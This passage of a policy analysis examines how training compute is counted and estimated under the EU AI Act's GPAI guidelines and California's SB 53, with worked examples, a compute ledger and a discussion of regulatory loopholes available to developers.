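artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists the two fallback values as though they were the rule. The mistake can change the result. A company that adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 6 × 10^25 has used about 8% of the original compute and is far below the real threshold of 2 × 10^25, but it is above the fallback value. The fallback values are nearly always the stricter test, so a company has good reason to estimate the original's compute if it can.

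The Commission set the threshold at one third of the original model's training compute, rather than a fixed amount, because training on the same amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. Under the 6ND formula, a company that fine-tunes all of a model's parameters reaches the threshold when it has used one third as many tokens as the original developer, whatever the model's size.

Most companies that pass the threshold have to document only their own changes and training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the company takes on the full duties, including notification.

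At least one well-known product appears to have easily passed the one-third threshold, although the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes doing so as exceptional. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of the model's compute went into additional training. If the other 15% was used to train Kimi K2.5, Cursor used more than five times the original compute. The company gives no total in FLOP, but the threshold depends only on the ratio between the two amounts.

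It can also be unclear who modified a model, for instance when a customer fine-tunes it through the original provider's online service and never holds the weights. The Commission regards control of the weights as an important factor. Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a training platform run by a third company, Fireworks AI, according to a Moonshot statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Because Moonshot did not run the platform, Cursor's training would hardly count as Moonshot's work.

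The final guidelines have a gap that the April draft did not. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the addition is only 31% of the original, so the second company is not a provider under the criterion. The laboratory's own model is below 10^25, so nobody has assessed its systemic risk. The draft would have added the two figures together if the second company could be expected to know the first. The Commission could still argue that the second company has significantly changed the model's systemic risk, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

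The guidelines also leave open whether successive modifications count together. A company that adds 20% of the original compute in each of two years has added 40% in total, but neither update alone exceeds a third.

### Open-weight base models under SB 53

California has no one-third rule. Under SB 53, the count includes compute from the original training run and from later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The statute does not specify whether that earlier model must be the developer's own.

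On the wide reading, a company that fine-tunes another company's model counts the compute that both companies used. The definition of a frontier model depends on how much computing power went into the model and does not mention who supplied it. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks the statute seems to require this, although the phrase he quotes from it, "pre-training, fine-tuning", is not in the definition. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative across initial training and later modifications, but does not specify whose training counts.

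The narrow reading relies on CounselStack's copy of the statute, which defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune another developer's model has not itself used 10^26. On this reading, its model may be a frontier model, but the company is not a frontier developer and has none of the duties.

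The narrow reading fits the words about the developer better, and it places the duties on companies that did the large-scale training. The wide reading is still possible, because the same definition refers back to the rule for counting a model's operations, and that rule includes the original run. The choice matters most when neither company reaches the threshold alone. If a laboratory uses 9 × 10^25 operations and a second company adds 2 × 10^25, the second company is a frontier developer on the wide reading, but neither company is on the narrow one.

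Curl gives an example of how each reading could go wrong. Airbnb makes extensive use of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Under the wide reading, Airbnb, a travel company, could count as a frontier developer if it fine-tuned Qwen for customer service. The narrow reading could let companies such as Cursor offer near-frontier models with little oversight. Judging by Composer 2.5, this second risk is smaller for companies that do most of the training themselves. If Cursor does 85% of a model's training compute, its own share passes 10^26 once the total reaches about 1.18 × 10^26, so the two readings give different results only for totals between those two figures.

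On the wide reading, a company that fine-tunes a model needs to know how much compute was used to train the base model, and it may have no way to find out. Curl points out that Alibaba has not disclosed the training compute for Qwen, so neither Qwen's users nor California's officials can look it up. Estimates may not help near the threshold of 10^26 operations. A base model with 400 billion parameters would have taken 7.2 × 10^25 operations to train on 30 trillion tokens and 1.08 × 10^26 on 45 trillion. If its developer published the number of parameters but not the number of tokens, a company fine-tuning it could not tell whether it was above the threshold. SB 53 does not provide a default value to use when the compute is unknown.

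Curl proposes counting all of the compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies that do substantial business in AI development. He writes that California's Department of Technology can update the definition. But according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*, the department's role is to recommend updates, so the legislature would probably have to vote on his proposal. Curl expects New York's attorney general to face the same questions.

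### Four test cases

The figures below are invented examples for the 10^26 threshold. Dividing each by ten gives examples for the EU's threshold of 10^25. The narrow count includes only the last step in making the final model, while the wide count includes all the training that led to it.

| Case | What the developer does | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | Trains and releases "Alder" (7 × 10^25), then trains it further (5 × 10^25) and releases it as "Birch" | 5 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
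| Merger | Trains two models (6 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25) and averages their weights | Almost zero | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Family of sizes | Trains a parent (1.5 × 10^26) and distils it into a smaller model (3 × 10^25) and a very small one (10^25) | 3 × 10^25 for the larger of the two | 1.8 × 10^26 for the larger of the two |
| Years of retraining | Trains a model (6 × 10^25) and updates it in each of the next three years (1.5 × 10^25 each time) | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |

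#### Two stages under different names

Developers commonly rename a model between stages, often for innocent reasons. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 derives from an earlier release called Kimi K2-Base, according to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases open-source Kimi K2.5 model with 1T parameters* (2026). The name doesn't affect the compute count in California or the EU. Under SB 53, Birch is a modified version of Alder, so the developer counts both stages. Under the EU guidelines, Birch inherits Alder's compute because it started from Alder's weights, even if the developer argues that the second stage was a new pre-training run and Birch a new model. The Commerce reporting proposal counted compute by training run, so a developer could have argued that the two stages should be counted separately.

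Splitting the work between two companies is more likely to keep a developer below the compute threshold in California than in the EU. Suppose one subsidiary of a corporate group trains Alder and another turns it into Birch. SB 53 adds together the revenue of affiliated companies, but not their compute, so on the narrow reading neither subsidiary has used 10^26 operations. The EU treats the second subsidiary's work as the first's if the second acts on the first's behalf. Even if the second acts independently, it has added well over a third of Alder's compute, so it becomes the provider of Birch and must count Alder's compute as well as its own. Casper and colleagues would close the gap in California by treating companies in a formal partnership as a single developer.

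#### Two models merged

Only the EU text clearly covers merging two models. Under it, the provider adds the compute used to produce both sets of weights, which gives 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at the EU's scale. SB 53 refers to "the original training run" in the singular and does not mention merging. An official could argue that the merger is a material modification of the first model and that the second model's training compute was used for that modification. The developer could answer that averaging two sets of weights takes almost no compute and that the second model had its own original training run.

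Developers often merge models that share an ancestor, and adding the models' totals then counts the shared training twice. Suppose two merged models took 6 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations to train, and both began with the same pre-training run of 4 × 10^25. The totals add up to 11 × 10^25, but the developer performed only 7 × 10^25, made up of the shared run, 2 × 10^25 more for one model and 10^25 more for the other. The Commission does not address double counting, but its wording refers to the compute "used to train" the weights, which suggests counting the shared run once.

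#### A family distilled from one parent

Whether the parent's compute counts depends more on how the developer makes the smaller models than on how closely they resemble the parent. If the developer trains them from random starting weights on the parent's outputs, neither SB 53 nor the EU guidelines add the parent's compute. The Commission states this exclusion expressly. Both smaller models stay below the thresholds, so both sets of rules have this gap.

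If the developer instead makes a smaller model by removing layers from the parent and training what remains, the smaller model contains some of the parent's weights. Under the EU rule on inherited weights, all of the parent's compute appears to count toward the smaller model's total, and SB 53 would probably treat the smaller model as a modification of the parent. Two models of the same size and ability can therefore have very different compute totals.

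The Commission's broad idea of a model makes it less clear whether a distilled model is separate from its parent. The Commission names distillation among the techniques that blur the line between models, then treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model. Read literally, that could make a whole family of models one model with the parent's duties. But excluding the parent's compute would then make little difference to a provider distilling its own model, so the Commission probably regards a model trained from fresh weights as separate. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers might regulate developers or whole families of models, since closely related models often behave alike and separate duties for each could be redundant, but they do not work out how.

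#### A model retrained for years

SB 53 and the EU guidelines both add the yearly updates together, so the third update takes the model over the threshold. Updates can also be much smaller and more frequent. Cursor, for example, releases an improved version of Composer several times a day by training it with reinforcement learning on real user interactions.

The European Commission reads the EU count as continuing after a model's release, since it expects providers to monitor their compute throughout the model's lifecycle. A developer could find some support for stopping at release in Recital 111 of the Act, which describes cumulative compute as covering work to improve a model "prior to deployment". Updates to a released model come after its first deployment, but each one also comes before the deployment of the version it produces.

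The total resets to zero only when the developer trains new weights from scratch. If the company in the example did that in the fourth year and kept the product's name, the result would still be a new model in both places, and the earlier 1.05 × 10^26 operations would not count toward it. If the company started from even part of the old weights, the EU count would include all the compute that trained them. The guidelines have no rule for reducing that amount as later training overwrites the old weights.

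## Deciding which computation goes into the total

Once a developer has established the boundaries of its model, it has to decide which computation to count. Most laws give little guidance on this. California's SB 53 names a few stages of training, and South Korea's draft notice covers everything related to training, with a vague exception. The only detailed list is the EU's, in Annex A.1 of the Commission guidelines, which interprets recital 111 of the AI Act. The list applies to the cumulative count for the 10^25 threshold, since the 10^23 criterion uses a narrower count.

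The choice of which computation to count can change the total considerably. The hypothetical provider in the ledger below performs 1.24 × 10^26 operations while developing a model. On the most likely reading of the EU list, 1.05 × 10^26 of them count toward the total.

### The general rule

Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, cumulative compute includes the compute used for any work before deployment that the provider means to make the model more capable. The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The European Commission thought a complete list impossible because training methods vary widely and change quickly. As a general rule, it asks providers to count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". Compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters always counts.

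These two formulas differ slightly because the recital refers to the purpose of the work, while the Commission refers to its result. A failed training run was intended to improve the model but contributed nothing to it, so an official would have some basis for counting it under the recital but very little under the Commission's rule. If the two conflict, a court could prefer the recital's wording.

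The Commission counts safety training because it updates the model's parameters, although a provider could argue, much as it could under the South Korean draft, that such training is not meant to improve performance. Erben and colleagues also advise against exempting safety training, because it is hard to separate from other training and can itself make a model more capable.

### Private synthetic data

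If a provider trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, it counts the forward passes that generated the data, including those for data it discarded. In the European Commission's example, a model generates 100 samples and the provider trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the provider needed all of them to find the 10. If a 100-billion-parameter model generated the samples and each was 1,000 tokens long, the provider would count 2 × 10^16 FLOP, of which 2 × 10^15 went into the samples it kept.

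Erben and colleagues would have excluded the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. They compare generating this data to preparing any other dataset, and they want the rules to treat companies that generate data the same as those that buy it. They also note that some developers keep one sample in ten and others one in a hundred, so there is no standard amount of compute per sample kept. But they acknowledge that a recital in the EU AI Act lists synthetic data generation, which left the Commission little room to exclude it entirely. Counting every sample generated, including those discarded, removes the need for a standard figure, provided the developer keeps records of what it discarded.

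In an essay written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as pre-training the model, which it calls a relatively extreme case. The data came from GPT-4o, a stronger model. The Commission's rule makes no exception for data from another company's model, so a provider that uses such data has to estimate that model's size, which its developer may keep secret.

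### What a provider can leave out

The Commission gives six examples of compute that providers "need not" include, so a provider may still count them if separating them out is too much trouble. According to Orrick, the Commission added detail on synthetic data and examples of exclusions after its consultation.

| Excluded compute | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
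| Purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming | It does not improve the model |
| Exploratory research, and failed experiments in generating data | It helps only through what people learn from it |
| Training the parent models used in distillation | None given |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | None given |
| Recomputing activations (intermediate results) | It only saves memory |

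A provider that downloads billions of web pages cannot know which of them a model wrote, so it makes sense to exclude public synthetic data collected this way. The reason is weaker when the provider generated and published the data itself.

The word "purely" limits the exclusion for diagnostic work. Suppose a provider has a model write thousands of attacks to test whether its new model will give dangerous advice. The attacks are purely diagnostic if the provider only measures how many succeed. If it also uses them to train the new model to resist attacks, the compute that generated them probably counts.

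#### Parent models and reward models

The Commission gives no reason for excluding the training of parent models, but Erben and colleagues describe a practical one. Nobody can reliably measure how much of one model's training compute has passed into another through its outputs, and the second model's provider may not know how much compute the first one used. UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers, draws on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed training compute.

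The exclusion covers training the parent but not running it. If the parent generates private text to train the smaller model, the provider counts the compute used to generate it as synthetic data generation. In another form of distillation, the smaller model is trained on the probabilities that the parent assigns to each possible next token. The Commission does not specify whether these probabilities are synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would count the forward passes that produce them, and the Commission's general rule seems to require this too.

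The exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". The sensible reading is that when a model is trained on its own earlier outputs, the provider counts the original training once and doesn't add it again for the model's role as parent. Read literally, the clause could let the provider exclude all of the original training, which would conflict with the rule that compute that updates the model's parameters always counts.

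A reward model predicts how good an answer is, so developers can use it to score answers automatically during reinforcement learning. Training a reward model does not count toward the total, but the list of exclusions does not mention using one to score answers. Erben and colleagues would count this kind of use when the results depend on the particular model being trained. The amount of compute is often tiny. In one preference training method they examined, used for Tülu 405B, a frozen copy of the model processes the same answers as the model being trained. Training and the frozen copy's forward passes together took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model.

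#### Recomputed activations

Under the Commission's last exclusion, operations that chips repeat only to save memory do not count in the EU. The US texts leave open whether they count. The reason for excluding them, according to the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, is that the extra operations replace stored information and do not make the model more capable.

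### Cases the list does not name

The annex does not mention ablations, abandoned runs or the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. The answers below are inferences from the general rule and the listed examples, and some are much more certain than others.

#### Ablations

Suppose a provider trains two small models that differ only in how they process long documents, finds that the second does better, and uses that design for its large model. The provider keeps neither set of weights and has only learned which design works better, so the small models fit the exclusion for exploratory research. The European Commission also says that the large pre-training run may follow "smaller experimental training runs", which suggests that it regards the smaller runs as separate.

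The exclusion for experiments does not apply if the final model uses more from an experiment than the knowledge gained. If the provider starts the large run from an experimental model's weights, it counts the compute used to produce those weights. If it trains the final model on private text that the experimental model generated, it counts the compute used to generate that text.

Automated experiments are harder to classify. A program might train 500 small models on different mixtures of data and pass the best mixture directly to the final run. These runs resemble an ordinary ablation because they contribute information to the final model, not weights or text. But the Commission excludes compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", and no person has to learn anything here, so the literal wording favours counting them.

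Including all experiments would greatly increase most totals. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. Over roughly the following year, the share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Denain and Wu caution that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so their share of the operations is probably smaller than their share of the spending. Even so, the exclusion for research may well remove more compute than all the other exclusions combined.

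#### A run abandoned and restarted from scratch

Suppose a provider spends 10^25 FLOP on a pre-training run, discovers that a fault has damaged the model, deletes the weights and starts again from random ones. The first attempt probably does not count toward the total, because it contributed nothing to the finished model except perhaps knowledge of the fault. The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving out discarded versions for much the same reason, as do Erben and colleagues.

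This inference is weaker than the one for ablations. The abandoned run was an attempt to build the product, not exploratory research, and it fits the recital's description of work intended to enhance the model. The closest example in the annex, a failed experiment in generating synthetic data, is a different activity.

The argument for leaving out discarded runs is weaker if the provider planned to discard some of them. Suppose it trains four versions of a model from different random starting weights, using 3 × 10^24 FLOP for each, and releases the best. Each version is well below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the four together used 1.2 × 10^25. The Commission counts the compute used to generate rejected samples of synthetic data because they were necessary to find the good ones, and the same reasoning could apply to the three rejected versions. The provider can argue that those versions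 left nothing in the final weights, but the same is true of the rejected samples. A provider in this position has good reason to ask the AI Office, which encourages informal contact during training.

#### A run resumed from a checkpoint

Returning to a checkpoint discards only the training done after it. Suppose a provider saves a copy of its model after 6 × 10^24 FLOP and trains for another 2 × 10^24 before finding a fault. It goes back to the saved copy and finishes the run with 3.5 × 10^24 more. Its chips have performed 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP in total, including the discarded training.

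The first 6 × 10^24 operations clearly count, because the finished model was trained from the weights saved at that point, and the last 3.5 × 10^24 count too. The 2 × 10^24 in between probably do not, for the same reason that a wholly abandoned run does not. The total is then 9.5 × 10^24, just below the threshold. To defend this figure, the provider needs a record of which saved copy it returned to and when, because its total chip hours would include the discarded part.

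Some developers produce the final weights by averaging several saved copies of the model. If one of those copies came from the end of the discarded part of training, the compute used to produce it would count under the Commission's rule on merged weights, and the total would go back up to 1.15 × 10^25.

#### Attempts generated during reinforcement learning

The compute used to generate a model's attempts during training very probably counts toward the total. The attempts are text written by a model, used for training and rarely published, so they fit the rule on private synthetic data. Even if "synthetic data" meant only datasets prepared in advance, as a provider might argue, the general rule would still cover the attempts, because the model could not have improved without them.

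Erben and colleagues reach the same result even though they would exclude ordinary synthetic data. They count compute that directly updates the parameters and compute that creates inputs specific to the model's current state. A model's attempts at a problem halfway through training are such inputs because they are useful mainly for correcting the mistakes it is making at that point, whereas a file of solved exercises can help train many different models.

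Attempts that don't change the model should also count, by the same reasoning as for the 100 samples. In a common training method, the model tries each problem several times and learns from the differences between the scores. If every attempt succeeds, the scores don't differ and the model isn't updated, but the provider still counts all the attempts.

#### Filtering data

Developers often use a model to select good training text, and the annex doesn't mention this either. Filtering improves the finished model, and not only through what people learn from it, so it probably counts under the general rule. Erben and colleagues would exclude it as data preparation. If it counts, filtering alone could put a model over the EU threshold, as the 1.2 × 10^25 operations in the earlier South Korean example would.

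### The ledger

The provider's complete ledger, in units of 10^25 FLOP, has eight items:

| Item | Performed | EU cumulative count | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training | 8.0 | 8.0 | Stated in the guidelines |
| Abandoned attempt, restarted from scratch | 1.0 | 0 | Inferred |
| Ablations | 0.6 | 0 | Inferred |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | 0.9 | 0.9 | Stated |
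| Reinforcement-learning samples | 1.2 | 1.2 | Inferred |
| Updates from those samples | 0.4 | 0.4 | Stated |
| Training the reward model | 0.1 | 0 | Stated |
| Evaluations | 0.2 | 0 | Stated |
| Total | 12.4 | 10.5 | |

The stated inclusions add up to 9.3 and the stated exclusions to 0.3. Whether the other 2.8 counts has to be inferred. The total would be 9.3 if the provider resolved every doubt in its own favour, and 12.1 if an official resolved every doubt the other way. Both totals are about ten times the EU threshold, so the provider must notify the Commission on any reading.

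For a provider one tenth the size, the same doubts determine whether it has a duty to notify. Its likely count is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. Leaving out the reinforcement-learning samples would lower the count to 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the provider would not have to notify. It should not rely on the lower figure, because the argument for counting the samples is the strongest of the three inferences.

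If the larger provider had started its final run from a copy saved after the first 0.7 of compute in the abandoned attempt, it would have to add that 0.7, for a total of 11.2.

### Gaming the exclusions

The smaller provider could bring its count below the threshold by publishing its synthetic data. This would remove 9 × 10^23 FLOP from 1.05 × 10^25, leaving 9.6 × 10^24, without changing the model. It might also publish its reinforcement-learning samples, which would leave 8.4 × 10^24. The annex does not specify when the data must become public, for how long, or whether the provider must also publish the samples it rejected.

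Publishing the data has a drawback for the provider, because competitors can then train on it. An official could also object that the reason for the exclusion does not apply, because the provider can easily distinguish data it generated itself from other public data. But the exclusion covers all publicly accessible synthetic data, so its plain wording would support the provider.

Moving work into a parent model can hide much more compute. Suppose a provider uses 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a parent with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The provider then has the parent generate 5 trillion tokens of private text and trains a model with 100 billion parameters on that text.

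| Step | FLOP | Counts towards the smaller model? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the parent | 4.5 × 10^25 | No |
| Writing the text | 5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training the smaller model | 3 × 10^24 | Yes |

The smaller model's total is 8 × 10^24, below the threshold. If the provider also sold the parent, it would have the full duties for that model. If it kept the parent for internal use, it could argue that the Act's research and development exception applies, though an official might answer that making a commercial product is more than research.

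The rule on private synthetic data partly limits this strategy. With twice as much text, generating it would take 10^25 FLOP and training on it would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold.

Developers use distillation to make models that are cheaper to run, so its use is not in itself a sign of evasion. Epoch AI notes that Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. It also cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its parent model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute.

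A provider could similarly put more compute into training its reward model, which does not count toward the total, so that its main model learns more from each sample that does count. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers partly credited a strong reward model for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact justify it, and it has warned that the list of exclusions may change. To designate a model, though, officials must first notice it, because providers only have to notify the Commission about models that meet the threshold.

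### The case for excluding anything

Counting safety tests toward the total could discourage providers from running them, even though the rule is meant to make models safer. Suppose a provider has used 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and plans evaluations that will take another 2 × 10^23. If the evaluations counted, they would push the model over the threshold and bring new duties, which the provider could avoid by testing less.

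Counting experiments would likewise penalise careful development. A company that tried 50 designs would have a higher total than a competitor that read about the best one and copied it, even if their models were identical. One experiment can also inform several models, so a rule that counted experiments would have to divide the compute among those models or count it in full for each. Counting recomputed activations would give a higher total to a developer whose chips had less memory.

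The argument for excluding parent models is weaker, because it rests mostly on providers not knowing how much compute the parent took. That is persuasive when the parent belongs to another company, but a provider that distils its own model has the figure. Similarly, a provider knows how much compute it used to generate synthetic data that it then publishes. In both cases the Commission could exclude only compute that the provider did not perform itself. This would not discourage safety tests or require anyone to guess a competitor's figures.

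## Estimating the total and stating its error

Once a provider knows which items count, it has to estimate the compute for each, because no method gives an exact figure. Erben and colleagues point out that drivers, compilers and chip instructions all affect how many operations a run takes. The European Commission therefore accepts any method, as long as the provider judges the result accurate to within 30%. It describes one method based on the chips used and how long they ran, and another based on the model's design and the amount of training data. A provider can use both, for example chip records for pre-training and the model's design for synthetic data.

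### Estimating from hardware

The hardware formula is C = N × L × H × U, where C is training compute in FLOP and:

- N is the number of chips;
- L is how long they ran, in seconds;
- H is the theoretical peak performance of one chip, in FLOP/s;
- U is utilisation, the average share of that peak that the chips achieved.

In its guidelines, the European Commission applies the formula to model H, a language model with one billion parameters. The model's developer reported 370,000 hours on H100 chips, so N × L is 370,000 × 3,600, or 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds. Multiplying by 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50% gives 6.59 × 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission prints as 6.5 × 10^23.

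The developer supplied the chip hours, but the Commission assumed 50% utilisation. Large training runs typically achieve 30–50%, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes how the research organisation fills in its database of models. At 30%, model H would have used 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP, still well above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23. The assumption matters more for model B, the image generator in the same annex. Its 200,000 hours on A100 chips, at 300 trillion FLOP/s each, come to 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP at 50% utilisation, just above the threshold, but only 6.5 × 10^22 at 30%, which is below it. A provider that close to a threshold needs to measure its own utilisation rather than use the Commission's figure.

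When a run uses several kinds of chip, the provider averages their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results. Utilisation (U) has to cover the same hours as L, so if a cluster stood idle for two days after a fault, the provider must either leave those days out of L or include them in the average for U.

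The choice of peak speed can also cause large errors. Every operation counts equally whatever its precision, but a chip typically performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A provider that enters the 16-bit peak for a run in 8-bit arithmetic can therefore count only half the operations. The European Commission's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, called for averaging across number formats as well as chip types. The final text mentions only chip types, although a provider can get the same result by treating each format as a separate period. If formats overlap on the same chip and can't be separated, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest format, which may overstate the total.

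A provider can also use the hardware formula to show that it does not need a detailed count. At 100% utilisation, which no real run reaches, H100s working in 16-bit arithmetic need about 2.8 million chip-hours to perform 10^25 operations. A provider whose logs show two million hours for all the computation that counts is therefore below the threshold. This works only if all the relevant computation ran on chips the provider can account for. Its logs do not cover the computation used to produce inherited weights or text it bought from another company.

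### Estimating from the architecture

The second method multiplies the number of passes during training by the number of operations in a full forward and backward pass. For large dense language models, the European Commission accepts the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. This is the 6ND formula with P in place of N. Model C has 0.6 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 0.6 × 10^9 × 36 × 10^12, or about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The provider doesn't need to know the utilisation, and can do the calculation once it has settled the model's size and the amount of data.

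The formula applies only to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models instead have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Suppose such a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for any one token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP with all the parameters and 3.6 × 10^24 with the active ones. Only the second figure describes the work done, and it is below the 10^25 threshold. The April draft defined P as the parameters active in each forward pass, which gives the right answer for both designs. The final text defines P as the total and restricts the formula to dense models, so a provider with a mixture-of-experts model has to use the general method of counting operations per pass. Calculating with active parameters follows that method, and both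 Erben and colleagues and Epoch AI recommend it.

The factor of six is too high when the developer freezes part of the model, leaving some parameters unchanged during fine-tuning. Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for each frozen parameter, because the computer doesn't calculate how that parameter should change. Fine-tuning one billion parameters of a 100-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens then takes about 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP, while 6PD gives 6 × 10^23.

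Long texts cause an error in the other direction. Transformers use attention to relate each token to the others in the context, the text that the model processes at once. This work grows with the length of the context, and 6PD leaves it out. Under the guidelines, the omission is negligible if the number of parameters is much larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. Almost every model passes this test, since one twelfth of even a million tokens is only about 83,000.

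The drafters probably meant to compare the context with the model's width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. In a standard transformer, the work that 6PD omits, as a share of the work it includes, is roughly the context length divided by twelve times the width. For a model with a width of 16,000, this is about 4% with a context of 8,000 tokens and 68% with 131,000. The effect on a whole run depends on how much of the training uses long texts. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000. A detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP for the model, and 6PD gives 3.8 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues put the difference at about 6%.

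Developers can avoid the approximation by using a profiler, a program that counts a model's operations directly. But Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some profilers count a multiply-accumulate as one operation. Chip specifications and 6PD count it as two, so a provider that doesn't check how its profiler counts could report half the real total.

### Recomputation and the meaning of utilisation

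Compute spent recomputing intermediate results does not count in the EU, and the 6PD formula leaves it out automatically. Whether the hardware formula includes it depends on what the provider enters for U, which the European Commission defines only as "GPU utilisation".

The technical guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) describes two measures that engineers use. Model FLOP utilisation is the number of operations that the formula requires, divided by the number that the chips could have performed at peak speed in the same time. Hardware FLOP utilisation instead counts all the operations that the chips performed, so it is at least as high. Monitoring software often displays a third figure, called GPU utilisation, which is the share of time that a chip was doing any work at all.

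For example, a provider might train a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, using 8,192 H100s for 30 days and recomputing all the intermediate results. At peak speed, the cluster would perform 2.1 × 10^25 operations in that time.

| What the provider enters for U | Value | Resulting estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Model FLOP utilisation | 40% | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Hardware FLOP utilisation | 53% | 1.12 × 10^25 |
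| Share of time the chips were busy | 95% | 2.0 × 10^25 |

The first figure is the right one under the guidelines, because it excludes recomputation. The second is above the 10^25 threshold only because it includes the recomputation the provider did to save memory. A provider that has only the second figure can correct it by multiplying by six eighths, or by a larger fraction if it recomputed only some of the results. The third is wrong because it uses the share of time the GPUs were busy as U, instead of the share of their peak performance they achieved. The Commission cannot have intended this, since its formula multiplies U by peak performance, but a compliance officer could easily make the mistake by copying "GPU utilisation" from a monitoring screen.

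The hardware method is not a separate check if it uses model FLOP utilisation. Engineers calculate that measure by dividing 6PD by the peak capacity of the chips over the run, so multiplying it by peak capacity gives back 6PD, including any mistake in the number of tokens. An official who wants to test a provider's figure should therefore ask for utilisation measured on the chips themselves, and then subtract recomputation from the resulting total.

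### How accurate the methods are

Specialists disagree about which method to prefer. The Frontier Model Forum considers both valid but calls the formula more precise and often preferable, and the hardware method useful for a first assessment. Epoch AI also prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because a hardware estimate usually requires a guess about utilisation. Erben and colleagues primarily recommend the hardware method for regulators because it is simple, it works for any training technique, and officials can check it roughly with a cloud provider's help.

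These preferences reflect different purposes. A hardware total is easier for an outsider to check, but it does not separate operations by technique. Erben and colleagues therefore advised against excluding particular techniques from the count, but the Commission later excluded several. A provider near the threshold now needs the formula, or separate records for each job, to subtract the excluded work.

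Erben and colleagues found that the two methods gave broadly similar results. For 23 models whose developers had published the necessary details, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite earlier work in which the methods never differed by more than a factor of two, even when researchers guessed some of the inputs. Those comparisons relied on published information, and a provider with its own logs should produce better estimates. Still, a typical gap of 40% is large compared with the permitted error of 30%.

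They proposed requiring providers to report both estimates and compare an average of the two with the threshold. The main text of their study uses the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures multiplied together), while the annex uses the harmonic mean, which is lower. For estimates of 7.5 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean of 1.02 × 10^25 is above the threshold, while the harmonic mean of 9.8 × 10^24 is below it. The Commission adopted neither average and does not require a second estimate.

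Outsiders' estimates are much less certain. In Epoch AI's database, the label "Confident" means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of three of the estimate. For an estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, that range is 2.7 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If a developer publishes almost nothing, Epoch AI can compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known, but this method is even rougher. Outside estimates can give an official a reason to question a provider, but they cannot settle a borderline case.

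### The 30% margin

The April draft had no general margin of error. It presumed approximations valid if they changed the result by less than 5%, a figure the Frontier Model Forum had also recommended for simplifications such as leaving out minor layers of the model. In the final guidelines, the European Commission replaced this with a single overall limit, requiring the estimate to be, "in the providers' best judgement", accurate within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission explained that precise estimates are difficult, for example before training is complete.

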